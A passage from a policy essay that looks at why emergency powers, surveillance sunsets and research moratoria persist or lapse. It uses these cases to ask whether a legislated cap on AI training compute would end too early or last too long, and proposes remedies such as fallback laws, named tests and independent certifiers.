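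Routine explains much of why temporary controls persist. On 24 March 2026, the US president renewed four emergencies, over South Sudan, hacking, Russia and the trade deficit. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, who wrote that the terrorism sanctions begun in 2001 kept being renewed because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". She adds that nobody wrote those powers with Venezuela or fentanyl in mind, though presidents have since used them for both.

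Presidents of both parties have used emergency powers for new purposes. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes how President Biden used the Covid-19 emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion in student loans. President Trump has relied on an emergency over energy shortages to reduce environmental reviews, while his administration obstructs wind farms. The Supreme Court struck down the loan plan, so courts sometimes limit new uses of old powers.

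Some emergencies persist because the problem does, as with North Korea's nuclear weapons. But a president can renew one without showing that the problem is as bad as before. In December 2026 the White House renewed its emergency over the drug trade although overdose deaths had fallen by 14%, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026). Drugs still kill many people, so the renewal may well be right, but the government has named no death rate at which the emergency would end.

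Most of the surviving emergencies freeze property or restrict trade abroad, and the people they target cannot vote in American elections. This may be as good an explanation for their survival as any of Higgs's ideas. The Covid-19 emergency, which affected life throughout the country, is the only one on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended. Congress normally needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency, because the president can veto its resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House could not override the veto.

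A president can declare a new emergency after an earlier one lapses. The Brennan Center found no sign that anyone renewed a 2020 emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid, but in August 2026 Trump declared a new one on the same subject (The White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

### Surveillance powers with an end date

When temporary powers need a vote to be renewed, legislators can use that vote to make them permanent. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set an end date of December 2005 for 16 of its surveillance provisions. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent.

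The other two provisions kept an end date, as did a power that Congress had added in 2004. One provision let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a case (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). The other allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to the next. The 2004 power covered foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group. Congress renewed all three several times (Congressional Research Service, 2020). They lapsed for a day in 2015, then Congress extended them and put new limits on the bulk collection of phone records. They expired on 15 March 2020 because lawmakers could not agree on wider reforms, according to EFF. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before that date.

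Of 17 temporary powers, 14 became permanent within five years and three lapsed after well over a decade. The end dates still helped critics of the surveillance, who used the 2015 deadline to win limits they might not otherwise have got.

The more recent lapse of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had even less to do with whether the power was still needed. Section 702 lets US agencies intercept the calls and messages of foreigners overseas without a warrant. In April 2026 Congress passed two short extensions after proposals for 18 months and five years had failed, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). In June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed. Democrats had objected to the acting intelligence chief, and Trump later tied renewal to an elections bill, according to IBTimes UK's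 *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The surveillance continues because a court had already authorised it until March 2027.

A training cap could also lapse because of a dispute over someone's appointment, even though the companies' largest models remained as dangerous as before.

### What research on sunset clauses adds

Legal scholars disagree about whether end dates help legislatures learn. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where a legislature will know more later. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Sofia Ranchordás, who has written a book on the subject, would combine the end date with an evaluation, which would help only if legislators acted on the result.

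*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, a 2015 article by Jason Oh, argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply if the temporary one lapsed, not on the merits of the temporary law. Suppose a senator thinks a training cap is too strict. The senator may still vote to renew it if its end would leave no rules at all for large models, but can let it expire if a permanent law would still require outside testing and secure storage of model weights.

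Few studies count renewals and lapses across a whole legislature. The closest evidence comes from American states, many of which schedule agencies or rules to end unless legislators renew them. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 comparison by Jones and Quandt. States with end dates for agencies had the most consistent economic gains, though the size of the gains varied. End dates for individual rules were associated with gains only where legislators reviewed the rules seriously and a rule lapsed unless they acted. These are correlations, and economic growth is a poor measure of whether a safety rule ended at the right time.

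Legislators may also value an end date because it gives them leverage. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives legislatures influence over agencies. If so, developers could expect lobbying and deal-making before each renewal of a cap, whatever the safety test results.

### Three controls that ended

In July 1974 a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria could spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for its grantees in 1976 and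 loosened them as evidence of safety built up over the following years.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. When the scientists replaced it with precautions, they had little direct evidence about the danger, and most of the people who decided were researchers who wanted to get back to work. The feared diseases have not appeared, but that does not show that a similar group would judge AI correctly.

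In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals. The government could meet this condition by itself, whereas California's moratorium on new nuclear plants depended on someone else finding a way to dispose of nuclear waste. Adopting the procedure meant that officials would review the riskiest proposals, but it was not evidence that laboratories had become safer.

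In May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready. He gave officials 120 days to write it, and they missed the deadline.

The US assault weapons ban of 1994 expired on schedule after ten years. It had prohibited making certain semi-automatic guns, and magazines holding more than ten rounds, for civilians. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew it as part of another bill, which then failed. The House never voted on renewal, although President Bush had said he would sign it. A study for the Justice Department found that renewal would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best, partly because older guns and magazines remained legal. Gun owners' organisations were well prepared to fight for the ban's end, and they didn't need to win a repeal vote because the ban would lapse unless Congress renewed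 it.

### Restraints on AI that ended early

Recent restraints on AI have tended to end early. The American reporting threshold of 2023 lasted less than fifteen months. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In May, two days before companies had to comply with the rule's main requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

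Limits that companies set for themselves have also been easy to end. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported that Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The pause may have ended for a good reason, since OpenAI first collected evidence from smaller runs, but nobody outside the company could require it to wait longer.

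In each of these cases, one president or one company could end the restraint alone. The main exception is the US limits on chip exports to China, which have been in force since October 2022. The government has loosened them at times but has also extended them to remote access. They reduce Nvidia's sales, but much of the burden falls on Chinese companies, which have little influence in Washington. In that respect, the export limits resemble the long-lived emergencies.

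### Which pressure would be stronger for a compute cap

A training cap would put most of its costs on a few rich domestic companies, their investors and their chip suppliers. The people it protected would be numerous, unorganised and unsure whether they had been in danger. That imbalance makes a national cap look more likely to end too early than too late, especially if one official can raise it.

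Blame would also be less lopsided than in other kinds of regulation. Patients rarely know about drugs that were never developed, but an AI company can name the model it is not allowed to train and the customers who want it. Pressure to lift the cap would also grow as companies bought more chips they could not yet use for larger runs.

Several things could reverse this. A serious AI disaster would give officials good reason to fear being the ones who lifted the cap. Companies just behind the leader might want to keep it, since it would let them catch up. If new entrants needed a licence that existing companies already held, even the leaders might come to like the cap, much as sitting tenants like rent control. An international treaty that required every member to agree to lift the cap could keep it in place after most members wanted it gone.

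A cap could even remain in law after it has lost most of its effect. If legislators renewed the same limit every year out of habit while algorithms kept improving, then after five years developers would still have to deal with inspectors, licences and paperwork, but the law would restrain very little and give the public little protection.

### Remedies for both failures

Making renewal harder guards mainly against a cap that lasts too long. In 2004, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that legislatures vote on emergency powers every two months, with the required majority rising to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule. Parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority but needs 60% for later extensions.

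Requiring a larger majority for each renewal suits a danger that fades, such as a riot or a flood. The danger from AI may grow as models improve, so the cap would become hardest to renew when it mattered most. A 60% rule would also have ended the assault weapons ban, even if that Senate vote had been final. The House vote for Section 702 in April 2026, 261 to 111, would have passed easily. A supermajority rule is therefore a better check on a contested control than on a routine one with broad support.

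An automatic lapse has little effect if the person who uses the power can renew it alone, as the emergencies show. It has much more effect when both houses of a legislature and a president must agree to renew it, but then an unrelated dispute can end the control. A permanent fallback law would limit the damage by still requiring developers to report large training runs, protect their models' weights and admit outside testers after the cap lapsed. By Oh's reasoning, though, a good fallback also makes legislators more willing to let the cap lapse. People who fear a permanent cap could reasonably accept that risk, but it is a serious one for anyone who thinks only the cap prevents a catastrophe.

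Publishing a specific purpose for a control helps prevent officials from keeping it too long or lifting it too early. The 2026 notice renewing the 2001 emergency said that "the terrorist threat continues", which could be true for another century. A cap meant to last until AI was safe would be just as easy to renew. The law could instead name the tests that hospitals, laboratories and developers had to pass. Officials would then have to identify an unmet test to keep the cap, or show that every test had been met to lift it. The law would also need to let someone challenge a false explanation in court, because American judges often treat emergency declarations as political questions, as Diamond points out.

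Separating the certifier from the enforcer removes a more direct conflict of interest. An agency that issues training permits has a reason to prolong them, because it has staff and a budget to protect. A trade minister who wants AI exports has reasons to end the permits early, so neither should decide whether the tests have been passed.

Separating the certifier from the enforcer doesn't help much if the enforcer controls what the public learns. According to IBTimes UK's account of a Wired report, the court that oversees Section 702 objected in March 2026 to how the FBI searched Americans' communications, but authorised another year of collection. The law left publication of the ruling to the intelligence chief and the attorney general, who had until 13 September. By 27 October they were 44 days late, and Congress was still debating renewal without the ruling. A certifier for AI should publish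 its own findings, on a date fixed in the law, before anyone votes on the cap.
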